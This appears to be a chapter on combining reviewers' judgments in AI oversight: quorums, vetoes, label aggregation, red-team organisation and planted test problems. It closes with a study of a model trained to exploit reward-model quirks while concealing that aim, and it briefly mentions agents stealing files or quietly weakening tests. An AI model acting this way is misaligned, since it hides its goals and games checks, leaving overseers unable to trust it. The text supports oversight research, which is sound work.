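Take the 1,000 health answers again, of which 20 contain the bad advice. Five raters judge them independently, and each catches 60% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If $h$ is the hit rate, the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ raters flag a bad answer is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}h^j(1-h)^{n-j}$$

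Putting the false-alarm rate $f$ in place of $h$ gives the chance that they flag a harmless one.

| Flags needed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bad answers caught, of 20 | Harmless answers flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 41% | 19.8 | 401 |
| 2 | 91% | 8% | 18.3 | 80 |
| 3 (majority) | 68% | 1% | 13.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.05% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.001% | 1.6 | 0.01 |

One rater would catch 12 bad answers and flag 98 harmless ones, so a quorum of two or three catches more bad answers and flags fewer harmless ones.

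Lowering the quorum from three to two catches 4.6 more bad answers but adds 71 false alarms, or about 15 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to one catches 1.5 more but adds 321 false alarms, or about 209 for each extra catch. The company therefore has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm takes a supervisor one minute and a miss could put someone in hospital, even 209 false alarms per extra catch may be well worth accepting.

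The base rate matters just as much. When exactly $k$ of the $n$ raters flag an answer and the base rate is $b$, the odds that the answer is bad are

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\left(\frac{h}{f}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-h}{1-f}\right)^{n-k}$$

In this example each flag multiplies the odds by 6 and each pass by 4/9. If a miss is $L$ times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should act when the odds are above $1/L$. This gives the best quorum for each situation:

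| A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | 2% of cases are bad | 10% of cases are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Act even without a flag |

In the bottom right-hand corner, five passes still leave a 0.2% chance of a problem, which is too high when a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm. A panel in that position needs better tests, because no choice of quorum will help.

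### When the raters share their mistakes

The first table assumes independence. Suppose instead that a quarter of the bad answers look fine to every rater, and that each rater independently catches 80% of the rest. Suppose also that a fifth of the harmless answers look alarming, perhaps because they mention an overdose, and that each rater flags half of these and none of the other harmless answers. Every rater still catches 60% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

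| Flags needed | Hits, independent | Hits, shared mistakes | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 41% | 19% |
| 2 | 91% | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 68% | 71% | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 55% | 0.05% | 4% |
| 5 | 8% | 25% | 0.001% | 0.6% |

Requiring one flag instead of a majority now adds only four percentage points to the hit rate and nearly doubles the false alarms. A majority vote almost eliminated false alarms among the independent raters, but here it produces as many as one rater working alone. As with the earlier blind-spot panel, you couldn't detect this difference from the individual rates alone.

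### Why a majority is often the wrong quorum

Majority voting owes much of its reputation to Condorcet's jury theorem, in which each person's accuracy is a single number. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, treat misses and false alarms separately and reach a different rule. In a large group of independent members, the quorum (the share of members who must raise a doubt for the group to act) should lie between the members' false-alarm rate and their hit rate.

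In a very large group, the share of members who flag a real problem settles at the hit rate, and the share who flag a harmless case settles at the false-alarm rate. Any quorum between those rates therefore separates real problems from harmless cases. A majority rule works only if 50% is between them.

Majority vote often misses subtle problems. Suppose 25 independent raters each catch 30% of problems and wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases. By majority vote, they catch less than 2% of problems. If four flags are enough, they catch 97% and wrongly flag 3% of harmless cases. Condorcet's theorem would be misleading here if applied to the raters' overall accuracy. If one case in ten is a problem, each rater is right 88.5% of the time, which would suggest that the majority of a large panel is almost never wrong.

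A quorum in the gap isn't necessarily the best one for a panel of five. As *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* notes, Nitzan and Paroush found that the best threshold depends on the group's size and how reliable its information is.

Marshall and colleagues find that rarer problems usually call for a lower quorum, whereas the table of best quorums above gives a higher one. The results differ because the table holds members' hit and false-alarm rates fixed, while in Marshall and colleagues' model each member adjusts to the situation. When problems are rare or false alarms are especially harmful, she flags only what looks very suspicious. Her hit rate may then fall below one half, and a majority of such cautious members will hardly ever flag anything.

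A panel should allow for the base rate of problems only once. If the coordinator sets the quorum with the base rate in mind, and each member also demands strong evidence because problems are rare, the panel counts the same reason for caution twice. It helps to tell members what probability of a serious flaw warrants a flag, such as 10%, and then to set the quorum using the hit and false-alarm rates that this threshold produces.

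### Radiologists who never met

The best data on real experts come from medicine, where the correct diagnosis eventually becomes known. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists, who had each decided alone whether to recall the woman for further tests. On average they recalled 76% of the women who had cancer and 34% of those who didn't.

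The researchers drew random groups of radiologists and combined their readings by computer. They chose each group's quorum using half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half. Five radiologists could either raise the hit rate to 86% with about the same false alarm rate as one radiologist, or cut the false alarm rate to 23% with about the same hit rate. The gains levelled off at around nine readers.

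These gains are much smaller than they would be if the radiologists erred independently. A simple majority of five such radiologists, with the same average rates, would catch 91% of cancers with a 21% false-alarm rate, better on both counts than either option above. The actual radiologists never discussed the cases, so the most likely explanation is that some mammograms mislead nearly everyone, much as parts of the radar problem misled Knight and Leveson's programmers.

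On average, the groups in Wolf and colleagues' analysis did better than their own best member. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, a 2016 study led by Ralf Kurvers found that groups of doctors did so only when their members were similarly accurate. His team combined more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, either by majority or by following the most confident doctor. When the doctors' accuracy varied too much, relying on the best doctor alone worked better. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) found that combining independent ratings also made the reading of lower-spine X-rays more accurate.

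Labelling groups can use these results fairly directly, since they also judge many similar cases separately and can test themselves on cases with known answers, but a review board can't copy the method because it has no large set of past releases with known outcomes.

### Listening more to the person who knows

When a panel does know how reliable its members are, it can weight their votes. Wolf and colleagues gave a radiologist who was right with probability $p$ a weight of

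$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the earlier panel with one reviewer who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time, the weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The two weaker reviewers can never outvote the strongest, so the panel is right 90% of the time instead of 79%. Among the radiologists, who were more alike, weighting improved accuracy only slightly over an unweighted quorum.

Specialists need separate weights for their flags and their passes. Suppose a biologist catches half of the biological problems and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless cases. Her flag multiplies the odds of a problem by 50, while two flags from reviewers who catch 60% of problems and wrongly flag 10% of harmless cases multiply them by 36. But her pass only halves the odds, so it is slightly weaker evidence than a pass from one of those reviewers. The board should take her objections very seriously but not treat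 her approval as clearance.

Averaging members' probabilities has a similar effect without anyone having to work out weights, because a member who has noticed a problem can report 90% while the others report 5%. MindBlog (2017) quotes the abstract of a study of people searching large images, in which averaging confidence gave better results than majority voting. The advantage should be greatest when expertise is rare and different people have it in different cases. On an oversight panel, for example, the only expert may be the chemist on one problem and the security engineer on the next.

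Averaging can, in effect, give one member a veto. If one member of a five-person panel reports 60% for every model, the average is always at least 12%, which is above a 10% threshold. If the panel judges enough cases, a coordinator can check for this by comparing each member's past probabilities with what happened.

### The trouble with a veto

A veto lets one worried member of a review board stop a dangerous release, which makes it seem the safest rule, but it also gives her a reason to distrust her own worry. Her objection changes the result only if everyone else approves, because any other objection would already block the release. She may therefore ask what she would believe if all her colleagues had approved.

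Suppose five reviewers have the same 60% and 10% rates, 10% of updates are flawed, and all five want to block any update with at least a 10% chance of a flaw. A member whose own test is worrying puts the chance at 40%. If her four colleagues ran similar tests and saw nothing wrong, the chance is only 2.5%. She doesn't know how they voted, but her vote matters only if all four saw nothing wrong, so she approves.

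Her colleagues can reason the same way, and then their approvals mean less. In the model's equilibrium, each member objects after about two-thirds of her worrying results. The board then releases 7.5% of flawed updates, compared with 1% if everyone voted honestly. A board of ten releases 9.6%, because each member leaves more of the objecting to others. It also blocks slightly more sound updates.

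In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found this problem in juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror who leans towards "not guilty" can reason that her vote matters only if all the others think the defendant guilty. In their model, a unanimity rule can make both kinds of error likely, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds here to releasing a flawed model.

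A better quorum removes the temptation to vote against one's own test result. With a quorum of two, a member's flag changes the outcome only when exactly one colleague has also flagged the update. In that case, the chance of a flaw is 26% if her test is worrying and 2.5% if it is reassuring. She should therefore vote honestly, flagging the update after a worrying test and passing it after a reassuring one.

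*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory on laboratory juries of three and six people, with and without deliberation. As predicted, many jurors under the unanimity rule voted to convict when their own information pointed to innocence. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. The paper accounts for both results by allowing for voting mistakes. A single mistaken "not guilty" vote prevents a unanimous conviction, so some of the protection a veto gives innocent defendants comes from these mistakes.

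The theory also assumes that people vote without talking and that the vote settles the matter. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication, or the possibility of a mistrial, and identifies conditions in which honest voting is a stable strategy. Under those conditions, unanimity does better than any other rule. Both changes suit a review board. Members who have read each other's observations don't have to guess what an approval was based on, and a board that disagrees can order another test, much as a hung jury can lead to a new trial.

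Few reviewers will do this calculation, but the board member who assumes the biologist would have objected reasons in much the same way. The coordinator can discourage this by asking members to report what their own evidence suggests and explaining that the quorum already allows for mistakes.

### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

A board can also lose an objection by voting on the wrong question. Suppose three reviewers agree that they should block a model if and only if its capability is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate.

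| | The capability is dangerous | The safeguards are inadequate | Block the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugo | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board approves the model by two to one if it votes directly on the release, but blocks it if it votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results. Each reviewer's views are consistent, but different majorities hold that the model is dangerous, that its safeguards are inadequate, and that the company should release it.

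Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the modern discussion to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on courts, though Poisson seems to have noticed a similar problem in 1837. No voting rule removes it entirely, because Dietrich and List proved that when questions are connected in this way, only a dictatorship meets four modest conditions: the rule must accept any consistent set of opinions, produce a complete and consistent result, decide each question only by the votes on that question, and respect unanimous votes.

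A board has to choose between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. Suppose each of three reviewers is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. When both premises are true, the board blocks the model 61% of the time if it votes on the premises and 49% of the time if it votes on the conclusion. When only one premise is true, the model is acceptable, and the board wrongly blocks it 17% of the time if it votes on the premises and 11% of the time if it votes on the conclusion. Voting on the premises is therefore more cautious here.

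Voting on each danger separately is the less cautious choice when any one of several dangers would be enough to block a model. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat but vote down every proposed reason for doing so. A three-member board could do the same. If Gita objects only to the biological risk, Hugo only to the cyber risk and Ines only to the risk of deception, all three want to block the model. But each objection loses two to one, so the board approves a release that none of its members supports.

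OpenAI reports separately on capabilities and safeguards, which lets reviewers judge each premise on its own. A board with such reports can ask its members for private judgments on every premise and on the release as a whole. If the judgments on the premises conflict with those on the release, the disagreement deserves discussion before anyone decides.

### Majority labels and better ones

Labelling groups often have too many cases to discuss, so developers usually keep the label that most raters gave. This gives careful and careless raters equal weight and discards information about how many raters disagreed.

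In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the raters' reliability and the correct labels together, without an answer key. It starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority's, and compares each rater's labels with that guess to get first estimates of their hit and false-alarm rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is bad. The new probabilities give better estimates of the raters' rates, and the method repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

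Suppose the Dawid-Skene model estimates that 10% of answers are bad, that one rater catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and that two other raters each catch 40% and wrongly flag 10%. If the first rater flags an answer and the other two pass it, a majority vote labels it "safe", but the model calculates a 69% chance that it is bad.

The basic model assumes conditional independence. If the two weaker raters have the same blind spot, the method may treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and classify the better rater's correct warnings as false alarms. Developers can guard against this by including some answers whose labels experts have already settled.

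The surprisingly popular rule, which Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, is meant to find the right answer even when only a minority knows it. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

In a hypothetical panel, 20 raters read an answer recommending two medicines that are dangerous together. Six know about the interaction. They flag the answer but expect only 30% of raters to do so, because they know the fact is obscure. The other 14 see nothing wrong and expect 5% to flag it. The share who flagged it, 30%, is higher than the average prediction of 12.5%, so the rule labels the answer dangerous even though most raters passed it.

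The rule can also favor an odd mistake that most people don't expect anyone to make. In groups of three or five, the rule works poorly because one vote changes the share by at least 20 percentage points. A surprising number of flags is probably more useful as a reason to send an answer to a pharmacist than as a final label.

### Is disagreement an error?

All these methods assume there is one right label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three reasons why raters disagree about whether an output is safe, and argues that majority voting mixes them up. Raters may misunderstand the task, for example by labelling the user's question instead of the model's reply. The policy may be unclear, as when it forbids offensive language but doesn't mention quotations in a history lesson. Or the raters may hold different values.

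More training helps with the first problem and clearer wording with the second, but neither resolves a difference in values. Suppose 100 raters judge a joke that mocks a group to which 20 of them belong. Sixteen of those 20 flag it, as do four of the other 80. That is 20% overall, so the majority label is "safe". The 16 haven't made a mistake that better instructions would correct. Someone responsible for the policy has to decide whether such jokes are acceptable, and she needs to see how the two groups differed to do so.

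For several years, researchers have been moving towards keeping this information. Jury Learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a model to predict how each rater would label an item. A developer then chooses the make-up of a "jury" whose predicted votes decide the label. The developer therefore chooses explicitly whose judgment counts, but the model can only extrapolate from opinions that real people gave on earlier cases. DICES, a dataset released in 2023, contains safety ratings of the same chatbot conversations by many people of different backgrounds, so researchers can compare groups instead of seeing only a final label.

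Oesterling and colleagues used DICES to test a way to find out why raters disagree. Asking raters is expensive, and people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. The researchers instead fitted a simple model to each rater's labels, using a list of 483 concepts that might appear in a text, such as ammunition. Each model shows which concepts lead that rater to call something unsafe. The method predicted AI raters' labels with more than 80% accuracy, and on DICES it revealed consistent differences between demographic groups. A pattern in someone's labels is only a clue to their reasons, so a developer would want to confirm it with the rater before rewriting a policy.

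Developers who replace human raters with language models may lose the disagreement between raters altogether, because a model can predict the majority label well without showing that a third of people would object. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict how human raters would split on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On the most contested items, models trained to reason towards a single verifiable answer predicted the split better than comparable conventional models in only 18% of comparisons. Newer models may do better.

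Keeping a model's probabilities preserves some of the information that a single label discards. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared the two for three language models on three sets of texts. On the two sets with repeated human judgments, the probabilities were closer than the labels to how people had voted. When the researchers used the models' outputs in statistical estimates and corrected them with a sample of human labels, the probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine comparisons. Without the human correction they did so in only five, so the probabilities are worth keeping but still need to be checked.

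A developer who wants to detect problems should store every rater's label, because a two-to-one split is evidence that the answer or the policy is unclear, even if the majority is right.

### One flag to ask, more to stop

Every quorum so far has determined both whether a doubt deserves attention and whether the panel should act on it. The first decision calls for a lower threshold than the second, so a panel can separate them by letting any single flag start an inquiry but requiring stronger grounds to stop a release.

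If any flag from the five independent reviewers started an inquiry, the panel would investigate 99% of problems and 41% of harmless cases. If the inquiry then confirmed 90% of the real problems and cleared 95% of the false alarms (both figures are invented), the panel would stop 89% of problems and 2% of harmless cases. A quorum of two with no inquiry would stop about as many problems, but also 8% of harmless cases.

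The result depends heavily on the quality of the inquiry. If the inquiry recognised only 60% of real problems, the panel would stop 59% of them, fewer than it would by majority vote. The inquiry therefore has to use evidence that could reveal the suspected flaw. When testers found GPT-4o slightly off, the A/B test could not show whether they were right, but a quick test for flattery might have.

This rule also gives members less strategic reason to stay silent. A member who assumes her four colleagues have all approved still estimates a 2.5% chance of a flaw. That may be too low to justify blocking a release, but it justifies an inquiry if missing a flaw would be more than about 40 times as bad as having to investigate.

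On a five-member review board, one member's flag might put the release on hold and require a named person outside the development team to investigate by a set date. The member would say what she saw and what result would satisfy her. The board would then stop the release if the investigation confirmed a serious flaw, or if at least two members still privately put the chance of one above the agreed threshold. If the investigation was inconclusive, the release would stay on hold, because otherwise the company could clear a doubt by investigating it badly.

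A red team needs only the first half of the rule for most findings, because someone can repeat the attack to see whether it works. One member's report should be enough to prompt that test.

A labelling group can't hold an inquiry into 41% of its answers, so it needs a first step that takes less work. Wolf and colleagues suggest that two radiologists read each mammogram and that more readers join only if the two disagree. Suppose each rater catches 60% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If three more raters join after a disagreement and the majority of all five decides, the group catches 67% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless ones. That nearly matches a full panel of five, with an average of about 2.6 readings per answer instead of five. However, the first two raters both pass 16% of the bad answers, and nobody looks at those again. A group that worries more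 about misses can send a random sample of the agreed passes to a third rater, which would also show how often two raters miss the same thing.

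## Assigned dissent and divided search in red teams

A rule that lets a single flag start an inquiry works only if someone raises one. When all five members of a board favour a release, the chair may want someone to argue against it. A devil's advocate does this because the chair has given her the role, while an authentic dissenter does it because she thinks the release is a mistake. The company pays a red team to make the model fail. The team doesn't need to argue against the release, because a working attack is evidence whatever the attacker's opinion.

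### Playing a critic and being one

Appointing a devil's advocate takes almost no effort and seems to help. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. That comparison doesn't show whether an assigned objection works as well as a sincere one.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate. The others in the group either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew she agreed with the position she was arguing, or knew she disagreed with it. The sincere minority did better than all three advocates, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with.

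The devil's advocate who believed her own case was as sincere as the authentic dissenter, but playing a role seems to have been enough to weaken her effect. A chair who asks a worried member to play devil's advocate may therefore be making her doubt easier to ignore.

An earlier study by the same group suggests why. People who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". A sincere dissenter may or may not be persuaded, so her colleagues have to deal with her reasons.

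Devil's advocacy worked better in *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), which used a task closer to a review board's work than creative problem-solving is. Among groups facing a hidden profile, those that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than those that talked freely. They also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. Waddell and colleagues warn that this could make a decision harder to carry out, and recommend the technique only for teams already used to criticising each other constructively. They also expect it to help less when the hidden profile is stronger. That seems likely, because an advocate who has only read the test results can't bring up a backup server she has never heard of.

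Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found a similar drawback among middle managers, who made better decisions with a devil's advocate but accepted them less readily. Unlike a laboratory group, which breaks up after the experiment, a release board keeps meeting. If the same person has to attack every release, her colleagues may start to discount her objections, so it makes sense to rotate the role.

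A board that collects private probabilities can check whether it already has an authentic dissenter, which is better than assigning one. If four members put the chance of a serious flaw at 5% and one puts it at 40%, the coordinator can privately ask the fifth whether she is willing to present her evidence. If nobody is worried, an assigned critic is still worth having, though she will probably achieve more if she has a day to try to get past the filters instead of ten minutes to argue that someone could.

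### What companies do with a red team's findings

A red team can prove that a problem exists, but the company still has to act on it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do or manage red teaming of generative AI at technology companies, outside contractors, universities and government projects. More than half had done this work for less than a year.

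Testing usually started late. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after the product was built, and four described red teaming that began just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework and a delay. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win. Another contractor's team broke into the system behind a weather-prediction product and paused its sensors. The defenders couldn't fix the weakness, which lay in the product's architecture. Managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

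These doubts were lost at the counting stage, like those of OpenAI's testers in April 2025, even though the red teams, unlike the testers, had working attacks. People with a strong stake in a finding being false can dismiss it even when it has been proven. The red-teamers' low rank probably made this worse. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

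Other practices kept red teams from noticing some problems at all. One manager told testers to avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed them, so nobody checked. Another interviewee said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs where the training suggests they should be. They then share the developers' blind spots, even if they never discuss an attack.

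A sample of seventeen people, recruited through social networks and referrals from one another, can't show how common any of this is, and their managers might describe the same events differently. Findings sometimes stop a release, as when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are cheaper and less embarrassing. A company could also decide before testing starts which results would delay the launch, and have the red team report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

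### Dividing the search

A red team also has to decide which areas each member searches. If each member takes a separate area, the team covers more ground, but nobody else will catch what a member misses. Members can check each other by searching the same area, but this leaves other areas unsearched.

Suppose two red-teamers have two days to test an agent's email and its file storage, which contain equally many flaws. In one day on either part, a tester finds half of the flaws she is capable of noticing, and in two days three-quarters. Each is blind to 30% of the flaws. The share they find together depends on how they split the work:

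| | One part each | Both test both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated blind spots | 53% | 58% |
| Identical blind spots | 53% | 53% |
| Unrelated blind spots, and half a day to learn each part | 45% | 37% |

Having testers search the same area helps only if they overlook different things, and the time they spend learning each other's areas can easily outweigh the benefit. Two similar engineers working on a complicated system should therefore divide it between them, while an engineer and a fraud investigator might do better to attack the same part.

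A team can also divide the search by type of problem, with each member checking the same material for a different type. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people in Menneer and colleagues' visual search tests missed far fewer rare targets when each looked for one type than when one person looked for all of them.

Dividing a search risks leaving some flaws outside every member's area. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked in a team of four that checked a social media platform's comment-writing bot. Each member had a quarter of a list of banned keywords, and their discussions never went beyond the list. A cruel comment with no banned words would have passed all four. No member would have been responsible, either, for a problem that appeared only when two areas were combined, like the leak through Dora's temporary folder. A team that divides its search should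 keep some time for attacks that go beyond any one member's area.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws are left. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

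Suppose one red team finds 20 flaws and another, searching the same system separately, finds 15, of which ten are also on the first team's list. The first team has found ten of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws, there must be 30. In general, if the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{20\times15}{10}=30$$

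Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about five remain unseen. This estimate is imprecise even when the method's assumptions hold. If both teams had found eight of the same flaws instead of ten, the estimate would be 37.5 flaws in total, 10.5 of them unseen.

The main assumption is that the teams find flaws independently. Suppose the system has 50 flaws, including 20 of a kind that neither team would think to look for. Those 20 would not appear on either list, so the lists and the estimate of five unseen flaws would be the same as before, but the true number of unseen flaws would be 25.

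Complete blindness isn't necessary for the estimate to go wrong. Take a system with 20 obvious flaws, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 40 subtle ones, each of which it has a 10% chance of finding. On average each team finds 20 flaws and they have 13.2 in common, which gives an estimate of about 30 when there are really 60. If the teams find an average flaw with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and these probabilities have a covariance of $c$ across flaws, the estimate comes out at roughly

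$$N\,\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+c}$$

It is too low whenever $c$ is positive, which means that flaws that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives good reason to expect a positive $c$.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also note that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimate with a correction based on experience. A red team could do the same only if it later learned what its earlier searches had missed. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial.

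The estimate can also be far too high. This happens if a manager tells the second team to avoid everything the first has tried, because the lists will then barely overlap. So the method works only for an area that both teams searched freely. A small overlap there is a good reason to keep looking, although the teams shouldn't stop just because the overlap is large. The company in the example should read the result as "at least five more".

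### When there is almost never anything to find

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool among other objects. As Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips recount in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, people missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who rarely find anything give up on each image sooner and want more evidence before they say a target is there. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers correct their last answer and showed that some misses are slips by people used to pressing "absent", but in harder searches many misses remain even when people can correct themselves.

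Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into the normal workload of a practice of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases then involved cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

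Rarity also matters for each type of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players of a luggage-screening game spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A labelling group that often sees bad medical advice but hardly ever sees instructions for making a poison may become good at noticing the advice and bad at noticing the instructions.

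A rater's hit rate therefore depends on how common bad answers are. If a company tests its raters on a practice set in which half of the answers are bad, then assigns them to work where 2% are bad, it will probably overestimate how many problems they catch. Reviewing logs and labels resembles these searches more than red teaming does, since red-teamers create their own cases, but a team that has attacked a model for weeks without success may also start giving up early.

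### Adding a second searcher

A second searcher should help if the first one missed the target through a random lapse of attention, but not if the target is hard for everyone to see. Experiments have had mixed results. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that in a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, when one searcher missed a weapon in a bag, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar and colleagues found a much larger benefit. They gave untrained volunteers 1,000 mammograms to search, 20 of which contained a mass. When two people searched in separate rooms, and a mass counted as found if either of them reported it, none of the 12 pairs missed any after correcting their slips. Pairs who sat together and agreed on an answer also missed fewer than people working alone.

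The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Kunar and colleagues' masses were easy to recognise once someone looked straight at them, so most misses must have been failures to look. Participants in the 2007 study also couldn't correct their slips. In later experiments with letters, Wolfe (2024) found that misses were mostly random, which favours adding a second searcher. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes displays on which people missed the same target both times it appeared almost twice as often as expected by chance.

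Kunar and colleagues' experiment also bears on the worry that people will be careless if they know someone else is checking. Volunteers in separate rooms knew that a second person would see the same images, but they did not search significantly faster than when they worked alone. However, they were paid volunteers in a two-hour session, and raters who do this work every day may relax more.

A second rater is therefore more useful for catching errors the first rater missed through boredom than for catching subtle ones. She should catch an answer that plainly tells someone to stop taking a medicine, which the first rater skimmed past at the end of a long shift. She is much less likely to catch a dangerous combination of two medicines if neither rater knows about the danger.

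### Planting problems

Panels can also plant problems so that members encounter them more often. Many countries already require this in airports, where software adds images of guns and explosives to the X-rays of passengers' bags, then displays a message afterwards that the threat was fake.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Mixing 50 planted Ts into 250 ordinary displays, and revealing each one after the student answered, helped students find more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms.

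The researchers then had students look for either a T or an O, and varied the share of each letter among the planted targets. The more often a letter was planted, the more students improved at detecting it. When every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at the items that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often. They didn't inspect more of each display than before.

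Planting example problems helps reviewers find more of the kinds of problem the developer already knows about. If a developer seeds agent logs with examples of file theft, its reviewers should get better at noticing file theft, but probably not at noticing an agent that quietly weakens a test. The developer should plant many kinds of problem, including kinds it has never seen in real use.

Planting targets isn't clearly better than adding a second reader. Chen and Howe compared the two at an equal workload. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and the time saved was spent on planted targets, so that 44% of the images contained a target. When the targets looked like tumours, planting raised both hits and false alarms, and people became no better at telling targets from non-targets. The study had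 only seven pairs of searchers, but Chen and Howe had hoped it would justify a clinical trial and decided against recommending one. Becker's students may have avoided extra false alarms because a T is hard to mistake for anything else. Real misbehaviour in a log is easier to confuse with harmless oddity, so a company that plants problems should expect more false alarms and have someone available to check them.

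Planted problems would be useful even if they didn't improve detection, because they let a group measure its hit rate. If a group reviewing logs catches 12 of 20 planted problems, it can estimate its hit rate for similar problems at 60%.

### A hidden objective in a language model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an aim it would not admit to, so that teams could try to find it. Reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, have quirks. The researchers taught their model about a list of supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit them even when users wouldn't want it to. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model separately.

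Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they analysed the data, probed the model's behaviour and used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective.

The experiment proves that people can uncover an objective of this kind without being told what it is, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often they would. With three successes in four attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The team that failed had less access than the others, which fits the view that access was decisive, but if exactly one team was going to fail for some unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The three successful teams all had both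 the training data and the model's internals, so the comparison can't show how much each one helped.

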